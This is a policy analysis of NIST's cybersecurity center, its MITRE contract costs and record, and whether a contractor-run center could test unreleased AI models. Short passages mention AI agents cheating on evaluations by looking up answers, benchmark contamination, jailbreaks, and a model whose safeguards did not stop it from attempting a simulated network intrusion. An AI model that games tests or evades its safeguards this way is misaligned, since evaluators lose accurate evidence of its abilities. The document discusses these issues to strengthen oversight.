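The contract's $5 billion ceiling is a poor guide to its cost because Congress has not set that money aside. At the average rate so far, NIST would spend about $560 million by 2039, or 11% of the ceiling. To reach the ceiling, it would have had to spend $200 million a year from the start. Federal agencies, states, cities and nonprofits may all use the NCF, according to an NCCoE fact sheet, so the high limit mostly gives NIST room to accept work from them.

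Three orders from the autumn of 2025 bring the total to at least $261 million. HigherGov lists the CVE order at $8.2 million and the two AI orders, one for manufacturing and one for critical infrastructure, at $19.8 million together. The true total is probably higher, because this figure leaves out the small Space Force order, and NIST has likely placed other orders and added money to old ones. None of the newer orders listed here is mainly for practice guides, so the total is becoming a worse measure of what the guides cost.

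A few large orders account for most of the early spending. Federal Compass, another contract database, lists 20 orders placed by November 2018, worth about $76 million. The five largest made up four-fifths of that, and 13 of the 20 were worth $1 million or less. NIST's power to refuse a task order is therefore less useful than one might expect from the number of orders. Refusing a dozen small orders would hardly have affected MITRE's income, but refusing the largest, worth $23 million, would have stopped much of the center's work.

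### Engineering, operations and facilities

Public records give a fairly clear picture of what the center spends on facilities, but a poor one of its other costs. HigherGov breaks down about $170 million of the spending by type, and 15% of it went to operating and maintaining facilities. Govly lists a $3.4 million facilities order for 2024–25, which is also about 15% of an average year's spending, so the 15% figure looks reliable.

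Most of the remaining money is labeled "other services", which covers both engineers and managers. The first operations order, which grew slightly to $18.6 million over five years, allows a rough estimate of the split. About half of the money that HigherGov breaks down for that order went to facilities. If the other half paid for operations management, management cost a little under $2 million a year. Engineering and technical support would then make up about three-quarters of MITRE's work under the contract, assuming that management costs have not grown much since 2019.

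HigherGov also reports average hourly rates for that order, $343 in 2017 and $142 in 2019, but they don't show whether MITRE is expensive. MITRE's pay can't have fallen by more than half in two years, so the bills probably included building costs and other expenses besides labor.

About 19% of the classified spending came through NIST's Working Capital Fund, which, among other things, handles work that other agencies pay for. This suggests that NIST's own research budget covered most but not all of the contract.

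The NCCoE as a whole costs more than the contract's $22 million, which excludes the salaries of NIST's own scientists and the products and engineers that companies contribute for free. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of those costs.

### How small the center is

MITRE's center for the Defense Department is about 35 times as large as the NCF. According to HigherGov, the government obligated $5.25 billion under that center's main contract between September 2018 and August 2025, or roughly $760 million a year. The contract's ceiling is $6.6 billion, not much higher than the NCF's. A single year of Air Force work there can cost up to $699.5 million, also according to HigherGov, or three times what the NCF received in its first decade.

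The homeland security center is closer in size but still much larger. It received $56 million in the first eight months of a contract that began in November 2025, according to HigherGov.

The NCF's size makes it a reasonable precedent for a small AI center, such as the one FAS calls TACK, but a weak one for a laboratory with hundreds of staff. NIST has never supervised a research center that spends $130 million a year, as SEI does. Even a center the size of the NCF would be large for CAISSI, because the House bill would authorize $20 million a year for the whole AI testing office, slightly less than the government pays MITRE to support one cybersecurity center.

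### What the center has published

In a draft portfolio from January 2026, NCCoE (2026) counted 22 active projects, more than 180 formal collaborators, more than 250 cybersecurity publications and more than 700 demonstrated products. These numbers are large for a center of this size, but two of them need explanation.

Of the 22 "active" projects, the center was still forming two and finishing six, which leaves 14 fully under way. The projects also vary a lot in ambition. Some are full demonstrations like the zero trust project. Five are profiles, which apply NIST's general cybersecurity framework to a particular industry or problem, such as public transit or ransomware, and one is an internal chatbot.

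The number of collaborators is also unclear. The NCCoE reports more than 180 organizations in one place and more than 180 agreements in another. Its list of current project collaborators has about 160 entries across eight projects, but many names appear more than once, including Google and Cisco, which are each in five projects. Counting each organization once leaves roughly 125. The higher figure may count agreements, or it may include members of a separate partnership program that advises the center.

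Practice guides make up a small part of the 250 publications. The only count available is zer0-kr's *SP 1800 시리즈*, an unofficial Korean list of the series. It has 37 guides, of which 32 are final and five are drafts. Six cover data protection, five cover health care, and five cover energy and industrial control systems combined. The center has also worked with banks, hotels, water utilities, manufacturers and emergency services.

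Dividing $233 million by 32 final guides gives about $7 million each. That overstates what a guide cost, because the money also paid for about 200 other publications, a building, and work for other agencies. The $233 million also isn't the center's full cost, since it omits NIST's staff and everything the companies contributed. NIST could calculate a proper figure from its task orders and timesheets, but it hasn't published one.

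### Three projects and how long they took

The zero trust guide, which took more than five years, was an unusually large project, but slow progress seems fairly common. A guide to TLS 1.3, the latest version of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, took about four years. The project was at an early stage in mid-2021, and NIST announced the final guide in 2025. TLS 1.3 makes it harder for companies to inspect traffic inside their own networks, and the guide shows how they can still do so.

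The NCCoE has been slower with a project to help manufacturers notice attacks on their control systems, work out what happened and get production running safely again. NIST released a draft description of the project in about early 2022. Four years later, the NCCoE was still only planning to publish a first draft of the guidelines. It had signed up 12 companies, including Siemens and Rockwell Automation, which make much of the equipment that factories would have to recover.

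The project on mobile driver's licenses has produced useful results sooner. A driver's license on a phone could let a bank confirm a new customer's identity without asking for a photograph of a plastic card, which is easy to fake. When a National Academies panel reviewed the project in 2024, it was new and still looking for collaborators. By January 2026 it had 30, including Apple, several large banks and the motor vehicle agencies of California, New York and other states. The team had designed a system, demonstrated it for financial services and published technical material, and was about to extend the work to government services with Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. The center's neutrality probably helped, since rival banks and technology companies all have to accept the same licenses.

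The third project tries to fix a problem inside NIST. Organizations that must use approved encryption can buy only products that have passed a NIST validation program, and the program receives more products than it can check. The NCCoE is working with 12 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and testing laboratories, to automate parts of the process, and expects to finish the demonstration in 2026. An obvious measure of the project's success is whether validation gets faster. Success is harder to measure for most of the center's other projects because their results depend on what thousands of unknown readers do with a document.

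These examples don't give a reliable average. NIST publishes the dates of individual drafts but no table of how long projects take, and small projects may well finish faster. But a typical demonstration seems to take several years, and some of the products in it will have changed by the time the final guide appears. The NCCoE publishes drafts along the way, which makes up for part of the delay.

### Who uses the work

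Most claims about the use of the center's work come from the organizations that produce it. The NCCoE says that several federal agencies have adopted solutions based on its zero trust demonstrations and that other organizations share the guidelines widely. It doesn't name the agencies or explain what they adopted. The claim is plausible, because federal agencies helped start the project, but outsiders can't check it.

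When MITRE announced the renewal of its contract in 2024, it credited the NCF with work on threats to space systems and health care, on zero trust and on digital identity, but gave no figures on how much this work was used. Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, said that NIST's review reaffirmed that MITRE was the right partner. MITRE had an interest in saying so, and the statement is weak evidence without the review itself.

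There is little evidence that binding rules or purchasing requirements draw on the practice guides. This is a weak objection to the center, since the guides are voluntary and describe particular products, which regulators usually avoid requiring. The government still asks the center for work. Its project on secure software development responds to Executive Order 14306, and Congress directed its work on protecting genetic data. These requests are good evidence that the government values the center, but they are little help in judging whether hospitals or factories follow its advice.

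Companies' willingness to return is somewhat better evidence, because taking part takes up their engineers' time. About 20 of the roughly 125 organizations on the NCCoE's current list are in more than one project. But a vendor may return mainly because a government guide is good advertising. Participation by organizations with little to sell, such as Denver Water and the state motor vehicle agencies, is stronger evidence.

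### What outside reviewers found

The closest thing to an independent evaluation is the National Academies' *An Assessment of Selected Divisions*, a review of part of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory in fiscal year 2024. It covered the Applied Cybersecurity Division, which runs the NCCoE. NIST paid for the review, as is normal for the National Academies, but NIST also chose what to present to the panel. The panel heard about only six of the center's 21 projects at the time.

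*Applied Cybersecurity Division* (2025), a chapter by a National Academies panel, mostly praises the division. It calls the driver's license project important, well planned and a good use of limited resources, and says American industry "derives enormous benefits" from the efforts of the division, its parent laboratory and NIST. The chapter supports this claim by describing the projects and gives no estimates of money saved or attacks prevented.

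The panel was more critical about measurement. NIST's laboratory judged itself by outputs such as papers, patents and meetings, according to the National Academies' *Overarching Themes, Key Recommendations, and Chapter Recommendations* (2025). The panel wanted the laboratory to measure outcomes, such as its effect on American commerce. It told the cybersecurity division to develop measures for each project, including the economic benefit to adopters and the reduction in risk where possible, and to apply them uniformly.

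It also asked the division to study whether the intended readers of its framework profiles were making full use of them, and whether the format suited those readers. This matters because the five profiles make up nearly a quarter of the NCCoE's current portfolio. Another recommendation was that the division explain how it chooses projects, so that it would not take on too much.

The NCCoE's 2026 portfolio lists criteria for choosing projects, including national priorities, NIST's expertise and repeated requests from industry. But the four numbers at the front are still counts of projects, collaborators, publications and products, all of which measure activity. NIST may be developing better measures internally, and a year is not long to put them in place.

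None of the panel's seven recommendations for the division mentions MITRE or its contract. An earlier National Academies panel also reviewed the division, again relying heavily on reports, presentations and tours from NIST staff. Such reviews are good for judging whether technical work is competent, but they are not designed to find out whether a sponsor is paying its contractor too much or whether readers act on a guide.

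No auditor or inspector general seems to have published an evaluation of the NCF or the NCCoE. The Commerce Department OIG's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) comes closest. It examined how NIST handles a public database of software flaws and whether NIST could reduce a backlog of unprocessed entries. The backlog was easy to count, and its growth gave the inspector general a reason to investigate. The NCCoE has had no such visible failure, so auditors have had less reason to examine it.

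### What NIST would have to measure

NIST could learn a good deal by finding out who has built something from a guide. Download counts don't show this, since many people download documents they never read. The National Academies panel acknowledged that NIST is constrained in surveying its users, and suggested other signs, such as problems that adopters report, outside contributions to NIST's documents, and the share of companies that come back. It also noted that NIST had commissioned economic impact studies years ago, which could serve as a template.

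Even a rough survey would help show whether the cost is reasonable. If a guide saved each organization that used it $50,000 in engineering time, about 440 organizations would have to use one every year to cover the average payment to MITRE. That is possible in a country with thousands of hospitals and banks, but it is far more than the "several" agencies that the NCCoE mentions. Savings from a prevented attack could be much larger but would be much harder to prove.

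Measuring a reduction in risk requires a comparison. The NCCoE's forthcoming guide for water utilities covers secure remote access, which lets engineers operate pumps and valves from elsewhere. NIST could offer help with the guide to a random half of the utilities that want it, then check a year later how many in each half still have unsafe connections. Comparing utilities that chose to use the guide with those that didn't would be misleading, because the ones that chose it are probably more careful to begin with.

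None of this would show whether MITRE was the right choice. For that, NIST would need to publish each project's cost, staff hours and dates, and compare them with similar work by its own employees or other contractors. The HigherGov and Federal Compass entries for the early orders list the amounts and dates but don't link them to particular guides.

### A productive workshop or an expensive publisher

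Supporters can reasonably describe the NCCoE as a productive neutral workshop. For a few tens of millions of public dollars a year, it gets competing companies to bring their products to one laboratory and make them work together. The companies contribute staff and equipment that the government would otherwise have to pay for. The work also has two benefits that a count of a guide's readers would miss. Companies learn where their products fail to connect, and may fix the problems for all their customers. Building a real system also tests whether NIST's standards are practical and helps NIST improve them, as the National Academies panel noted.

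Critics can argue from the same record that the center is an expensive publisher. It often takes years to describe how to combine products that are already on the market, which vendors would have some reason to explain to their customers anyway. The guides are long and technical, so they are most useful to organizations that already have security engineers. After more than a decade, NIST still reports how much it publishes and not what changed as a result, and a private company that knew so little about whether customers used its product would have trouble justifying the expense.

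The supporters have the better case on the workshop itself, because companies keep joining and, in the driver's license project, competitors agreed to work on a problem that none of them could solve alone. The critics are right that the guides' effect on security is unproven. It could be large, but NIST has had ample time to collect better evidence.

MITRE's share of the credit or blame for the center's work is unknown, because its engineers work alongside NIST's scientists and the vendors' staff. A guide might be good mainly because a NIST scientist understood the problem, or late because a vendor's software didn't work.

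Comparing the NCCoE before and after MITRE's arrival doesn't help much either. The center ran without an FFRDC for only its first two and a half years, when it would have published little under any arrangement. Its later growth coincided with a sharp rise in public concern about cyberattacks, which would have brought in companies and money no matter who employed the engineers.

The record therefore indicates that NIST can run a small center through MITRE for a decade, keep companies participating and publish competent work, but it doesn't show whether an FFRDC did this better or more cheaply than federal employees or an ordinary contractor would have. If Commerce sponsors an AI center, it could avoid the same uncertainty by requiring the operator, from the first task order, to report each evaluation's cost, its duration and the decisions it affected. NIST could ask MITRE for similar figures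 now, before it has to decide whether to extend the contract beyond September 2029.

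## Whether testing unreleased AI models is the same kind of work

Testing an unreleased AI model differs from most of what MITRE does at the NCCoE, although it uses some of the same skills. At the NCCoE, companies volunteer products they already sell and help government engineers make the products work together. An AI evaluator looks for dangerous abilities in a model before its release, and the developer may lose a lot if the evaluator finds any.

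### The two jobs compared

| | NCCoE demonstration project | Pre-release test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the staff examine | How products from several companies work together | What one model can do, and how well its safeguards hold |
| Who supplies it | Vendors that answer a public invitation | The developer, under a voluntary agreement |
| What the supplier gains | Publicity, and early notice of problems connecting to other products | Government expertise, and early notice of dangers |
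| What the government publishes | Full instructions and test results | Usually little or nothing |
| How long it takes | Often several years | Days or weeks |
| What a bad result costs the supplier | A gap noted in a guide | New safeguards, a delay, or possibly limits on who may use the model |

Most of these differences follow from the purpose of the work. The NCCoE and the vendors both want to show that a kind of security is practical, so when two products fail to connect, everyone in the laboratory wants to fix the fault. An AI evaluator who finds a fault has to report it even if that disrupts the developer's plans. Developers have reasons to want accurate tests, since a dangerous release could lead to lawsuits and new laws, but they also want to release on time.

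AI models are also harder to test fairly. A firewall does much the same thing in a laboratory as in an office, but an AI agent may score well without doing the task, for instance by looking up the answer online. Evaluators therefore have to read records of what the model did and can't rely on the score alone. Cheating in agent evaluations is a serious enough problem that NIST features an article about it on CAISI's page.

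### How the government gets access to unreleased models

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Each agreement gave it access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart, UK AISI, to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Late that year the two institutes reported on joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. UK AISI lists both tests as pre-release evaluations.

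In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements built on earlier voluntary ones, with terms renegotiated to fit the AI Action Plan, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

CAISI planned to study versions of the models with reduced safeguards or none. An ordinary version refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it to write attack software may learn only that it refuses, not what it could do for someone who found a jailbreak. Testers can measure what the model is capable of using a version without safeguards, and test the ordinary version separately to see how well the safeguards work.

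An evaluator testing an unreleased AI model has a more dangerous product than any customer can buy. The NCCoE's laboratory has had much less to protect because its projects use products already on the market.

Some of the testing is classified, and officials from across the government can take part through an interagency taskforce. Secrecy lets the testers use what the government knows about weapons and cyberattacks, but it keeps developers from checking the questions. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, wrote that CAISI would need to publish what it was testing for, "not just who it's testing with." NIST later removed its press release about the May agreements.

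Developers expect something in return for access. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that tests for national security risks depend on expertise that only governments have, and that the company will use what it learns when designing its products. Microsoft and NIST are also working together on test methods, including shared datasets and procedures.

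This joint work resembles the NCCoE's. Microsoft probably knows better than any outsider how its models fail, so NIST should take its advice on methods seriously. But if Microsoft sees the questions that NIST later uses, its models' scores will be less informative. NIST could develop the methods with companies but write the final questions without them.

The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the government another way to access unreleased models, but only to assess their cyber abilities. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the government can have access to it for up to 30 days and helps the developer choose the trusted partners that receive it next. The public release may come later. The framework must protect the developer's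 intellectual property and confidential information, and the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

NIST has only a small role in this process, because the departments in charge only have to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. A center sponsored by Commerce would do this testing only if those departments wanted its help. CAISI's agreements with developers matter more to such a center, since they can also cover biological and chemical risks.

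It isn't clear how the two routes fit together. The White House's testing framework was still secret in October, when Conner listed some of the questions this left open, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

The administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's institute new models before release. It then withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A lasting ban would have hurt American testing too, because the two governments' testers have often worked together.

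### What a security concern can cost a developer

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department cited a security concern in barring foreign nationals, including employees of American companies, from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them.

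The department apparently acted on another company's tip about a loophole in the models' safeguards rather than on a government test, and the classified testing under the executive order could not yet have begun, according to the Brennan Center. But a test could easily find a similar loophole, and developers now know that the department might respond the same way.

The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls turned the framework into a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only." That may overstate the case, since the order does not penalize developers that decline to take part. But a developer that has seen a competitor's models become unavailable for weeks may still feel it has little choice.

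The episode complicates the case for having Commerce sponsor an AI center, because the department would both pay the testers and impose the export controls. The House bill's ban on using developers' information to regulate them would help. Without such a law, developers have a reason to tell the testers as little as they can.

Vendors at the NCCoE face nothing similar. The zero trust guide recorded a gap in the system built around Zscaler's products, but Zscaler could keep selling them.

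If a rival did start Anthropic's trouble, evaluators will also have to deal with companies that report each other's faults. A tip can be true even when it benefits the company that sent it, so the government needs someone who works for neither company and can check it within days.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

NIST's news list shows no report on an unreleased American model after the one on o1, but CAISI has published detailed evaluations of Chinese models. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (NIST, 2026) on May 1. CAISI ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that setup mistakes were not lowering the scores.

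The nine benchmarks covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two used material that is not public: ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting a program in another programming language.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
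|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

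DeepSeek's model came close to the best American ones in science and mathematics but did much worse at hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench. One possible reason is that its training data included questions from public benchmarks. Its good score on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and its poor score on PortBench fit this explanation. The hacking result fits less well, because the model did badly even though CAISI built that benchmark from challenges on a university's cybersecurity platform.

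To combine the results, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty for every task, and assumes that a model solves a task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI put the capabilities on a scale where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, so a model rated 200 points above a task's difficulty would solve it about three times in four. Opus 4.6 was 199 points above DeepSeek's model, so its odds of solving any given task were about three times as high.

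CAISI fitted this scale to 35 models and 16 benchmarks and drew trend lines for the best American and Chinese models. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. An outside evaluator is most useful in a case like this, where the developer chose which benchmarks to report.

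The overall rating is less useful for deciding whether a model is dangerous. Each of the five subjects counts equally, so a high score in mathematics contests can make up for a low score in hacking. Only one of the nine benchmarks tests hacking, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on it from a sample of the tasks. CAISI also gave every model the same basic tools and a limited number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That makes the comparison fair, but an attacker with better tools and more tokens might get better results from the model.

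CAISI also compared prices. DeepSeek's model cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Buyers and officials who follow competition with China can use this information, but it has little to do with safety.

All this was quick by the NCCoE's standards. CAISI finished assessing another Chinese model 22 days after its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI and the British institute published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) one week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model, before its weights were due to become public.

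Because of how Moonshot's Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers ran only a few cyber tests on it and based its overall hacking rating on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. They still found that it completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The best closed models had succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

### A middle case at NIST

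NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) program, a testbed started in July 2026, falls between the NCCoE's projects and testing models for dangerous abilities. NIST (2026) describes it as a neutral third party that tests models on hidden data. Some participants supply a dataset and a task, and others supply models. Dataset owners learn how well the leading models do the task without having to run a test, and developers learn how their models compare with others.

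The program is still very small. It started with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests automatically, and will take models in the order they arrive.

AITE resembles the NCCoE in that companies volunteer and know beforehand what NIST will publish. But AITE judges each model individually and compares it with its competitors, which the NCCoE avoids doing with products. NIST plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with their uncertainty. The stakes are modest, because although a poor score on genomic data might embarrass a developer, the government seems very unlikely to restrict a model over it.

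An AI center could, like AITE, keep the test data away from developers and settle the terms of publication before anyone knows the result. Other features of AITE would not suit tests for dangerous abilities. NIST protects AITE's data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that is not secret, so the program can't use classified questions. A queue would also work poorly for a model that the government may have for only 30 days.

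NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns that results on the program's few tasks may not apply to new ones. Safety tests have the same weakness, with worse consequences, because an attacker needs only one success. A model that fails 41 hacking tasks might succeed at a 42nd.

### What an AI center could take from the NCCoE

The neutral handling of competitors' property carries over best. NIST made this argument for the NCF in 2014, and it applies even more strongly to AI developers, who guard their unreleased models closely. But the NCCoE's good record is weaker evidence than it may seem. There was less to steal, because vendors could usually buy a rival's product to study it. An AI center would have to protect models that nobody could buy, some of which would lack safeguards.

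A shared laboratory would be useful too. Evaluators can compare models fairly only if they run them with the same tools and limits, and it would be wasteful for every agency to build its own laboratory. The NCCoE's engineers also know how to build realistic company networks, a skill AI testers need.

Attacking the simulated network in the Kimi K3 test takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. NIST acknowledges that the network has no active defenders or defensive software, and that the test doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. The NCCoE has spent years installing real defensive products on the networks of imaginary companies. If its engineers built the target, the test would be much better evidence of whether a model could break into a well-protected company. The vendors would have to agree, and some might not want the public to learn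 that an AI model had beaten their product.

Running real evaluations could also show whether NIST's guidance on AI testing is practical, just as the NCCoE's projects test NIST's security standards. CAISI has drafted a guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyze their results, as CAISI did for DeepSeek. A center that ran many evaluations would soon discover which parts of this advice were too slow or expensive to follow.

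The NCCoE's way of publishing would not work for tests of dangerous abilities. Its vendors help write the guides and have little reason to object to what they say. If an AI evaluator needs the developer's consent to publish, it will mostly publish good news. It would be better for the developer to agree, before testing begins, that the evaluator will publish a short summary after the model's release, whatever the result. The evaluator could leave out details that would help an attacker.

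Projects that last for years are also too slow for testing a particular model, which may be out of date before the final draft is finished. They are better suited to preparing the tests. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark took 20 months to build, and a realistic network with working defenses might take as long. An FFRDC could do this slower work while CAISI's staff ran the finished tests on each new model, although somebody would have to keep replacing tests that had become too easy.

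Reliance on suppliers' goodwill is the hardest part of the NCCoE's approach to give up, because the government relies on it now. If a vendor leaves an NCCoE project, the center can usually find another that sells something similar, but if OpenAI withdraws its newest model, testing Google's won't show what OpenAI's can do.

The government has some influence as a customer. According to NIST, CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI at the purchasing stage for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models. Companies that want federal business have a reason to cooperate with those tests. But agencies normally buy models that are already on the market, so this influence does little to secure access before release. Only a law could require companies to give that access, and neither the House bill nor the executive order does so.

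### MITRE's ties to the AI industry

MITRE would be an obvious candidate to run an AI center. It does not sell a general-purpose AI model, so it has little to gain if a developer's model does badly. It also has staff with security clearances and long experience studying cyberattacks.

MITRE works closely with some of the companies it would be testing, as it did with Google and Microsoft on the zero trust guide. In 2020, MITRE and Microsoft led a group that published a catalog of attacks on machine learning systems, which MITRE now maintains as ATLAS. This work is useful to the public and gives MITRE relevant expertise, but it also means some MITRE engineers would be judging the products of people they work with regularly.

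MITRE also depends on a chip maker, Nvidia. It built its Federal AI Sandbox, which lets agencies experiment with AI, around an Nvidia supercomputer. Nvidia supplies many leading AI developers and publishes its own models. Buying its chips at the normal price is hardly a conflict of interest, since almost everyone in AI does so. Free equipment or a large discount would be different, and Commerce should require MITRE to disclose either.

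MITRE's own AI projects are a greater concern. The two centers it operates for NIST develop AI agents for factories and critical infrastructure. Developers often build such agents on another company's model. If MITRE's agents relied on an OpenAI model, for example, a finding that the model was unsafe could set back MITRE's project. When Craig Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director, announced the award, he said the goal was to "remove barriers to American AI innovation," according to NIST. An organization paid to speed up the use of AI may be reluctant to report safety problems that could delay it.

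MITRE's work for agencies that buy AI creates a similar problem. Suppose one MITRE team helps the Internal Revenue Service choose a model to answer taxpayers' questions. If another team later finds that the model leaks private information, its finding will criticize its colleagues' advice and embarrass a client. MITRE could keep the teams apart, but both would ultimately report to the same senior managers.

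CAISI has a milder version of these conflicts. It is the industry's main contact in the government, it promotes American technology abroad, and it helps evaluate models for federal purchasing. The tension between promoting AI and judging it would remain whether the testing stayed at CAISI or moved to MITRE.

MITRE's tests of cybersecurity products are closer to AI evaluation than anything the NCCoE does, so they are better evidence of how MITRE would behave. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's staff imitate known hacking groups and publish what each company's product detected. MITRE doesn't rank the products, but readers can see which ones missed an attack, so it can evidently publish unflattering facts about a named product. However, it can't make companies take part. They volunteer and pay a fee, and Microsoft and two other large vendors skipped the 2025 round.

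MITRE also has some experience with AI models. In 2025 its researchers published OCCULT, a method for measuring how much language models could help with cyberattacks, and tried it on models including DeepSeek-R1. Those models were already public, so the work is better evidence of MITRE's technical ability than of how it would handle a developer's secrets or a dispute over an unreleased product.

The case for MITRE is strongest for hacking tests, where it has relevant experience and its conflicts of interest look easier to manage than those of suppliers that take money from AI developers. The case is weaker for biological and chemical risks, where specialist firms probably know more. Before giving MITRE either kind of work, Commerce should ask it to list the models it uses in its own projects and those it has recommended to agencies. Commerce could then have someone else evaluate those models.

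## Whether a contractor-run center would be better staffed, steadier and more independent

Since April 2026, CAISSI has lost two directors, stopped publishing some of its findings and come under closer White House control. An FFRDC run by MITRE or a similar organization would probably have kept its technical leaders through the changes above them. But it would have had little more freedom to publish, and it would have needed more supervision than CAISSI can provide.

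### Pay

FAS's main argument for the National AI Laboratory is that a contractor can hire outside the federal rules. Pay for most federal employees is capped at just under $200,000 a year, however scarce their skills are. NIST has its own system of pay bands, but the same cap applies to nearly all its staff. The House bill would raise the cap for 15 experts to the vice president's official salary, about $290,000.

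| Employer | Approximate salary for an experienced AI or security engineer |
|---|---|
| CAISSI, under ordinary federal rules | Up to just under $200,000 |
| CAISSI, for up to 15 experts under the House bill | Up to about $290,000 |
| MITRE | About $130,000 to somewhat over $200,000 |
| Leading AI companies | About $300,000 to $500,000 or more, plus shares |

The figures for MITRE and the companies are rough and come from salaries they advertised in 2025. The companies have probably raised theirs since, and the shares they give employees can be worth more than the salary.

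MITRE therefore pays about what CAISI can. A researcher who leaves an AI company for MITRE gives up nearly as much pay as one who leaves for the government, so a center modeled on the NCF would hardly narrow the pay gap with AI companies if it paid MITRE's usual salaries.

A different operator could pay more. The government reimburses contractors for salaries of more than $600,000 a year if the pay is reasonable for the job. If a center paid 20 specialists $400,000 each instead of $200,000, it would spend an extra $4 million a year before benefits. A center the size of the NCF could afford that, although it equals two-fifths of CAISSI's budget. But the contractor's engineers would earn twice as much as the federal scientists who checked their work, and some of those scientists would apply to join the contractor.

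How much this matters depends on the job. Few people can study a new model's inner workings or design a convincing test for deception, and AI companies compete hard for them. Many more can build a realistic computer network or run a finished benchmark, and MITRE already hires such engineers at its normal rates. An evaluation center needs both kinds of people, but only a few of the first kind.

Some of the first kind will also take a large pay cut. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 and has still recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, agreed to lead the American office despite the lower federal pay.

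### Hiring rules

CAISSI's immediate problem is that it has no jobs to offer. In March, Smith (2026) reported in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that the office was looking for software engineers, AI researchers and specialists in cybersecurity and biology. By the end of September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, each with a note that it was not hiring. NIST doesn't give a reason, but the small budget is probably one. Better pay would still help CAISSI keep its staff, some of whom have left this year.

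A contractor's freedom to choose whom it hires may matter more than its freedom to set pay. CAISI employs only US citizens, and its staff must work in person in Washington or San Francisco. A contractor could employ permanent residents and people on work visas for unclassified projects, and let some of them work elsewhere. Many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens, so this would considerably enlarge the pool of candidates.

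Being able to hire noncitizens helps less with the most sensitive work. Noncitizens can rarely get access to classified tests, and the export restrictions of June 2026 would also have stopped those at an evaluation center from testing Anthropic's two newest models. A center could have its noncitizens work on test methods and public models, but a small team is harder to run when its members have different access.

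CAISI can already get around some of the rules by borrowing people. Smith reported that it planned to use guest researchers and work with nonprofits as well as hire staff. One of its teams takes research associates through a National Academies program. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also allows an agency to borrow staff from universities, certain nonprofits and existing FFRDCs for up to two years, with a possible extension. The lender can keep paying the person's usual salary and bill the agency for it. AI companies can't lend staff under this law, which avoids a conflict of interest because CAISI tests their models.

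Borrowed staff leave when their terms end, so an office that depended on them would keep losing what they had learned. But borrowing perhaps a dozen scarce specialists is much quicker than founding an FFRDC. A new center becomes more attractive if Commerce wants 50 or 100 people and Congress will pay for them. CAISI could also use that money to hire more people, so the fair comparison is between an FFRDC and a government office with the same budget.

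### Changes at the top of CAISSI

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It has spent much of 2026 without a permanent director.
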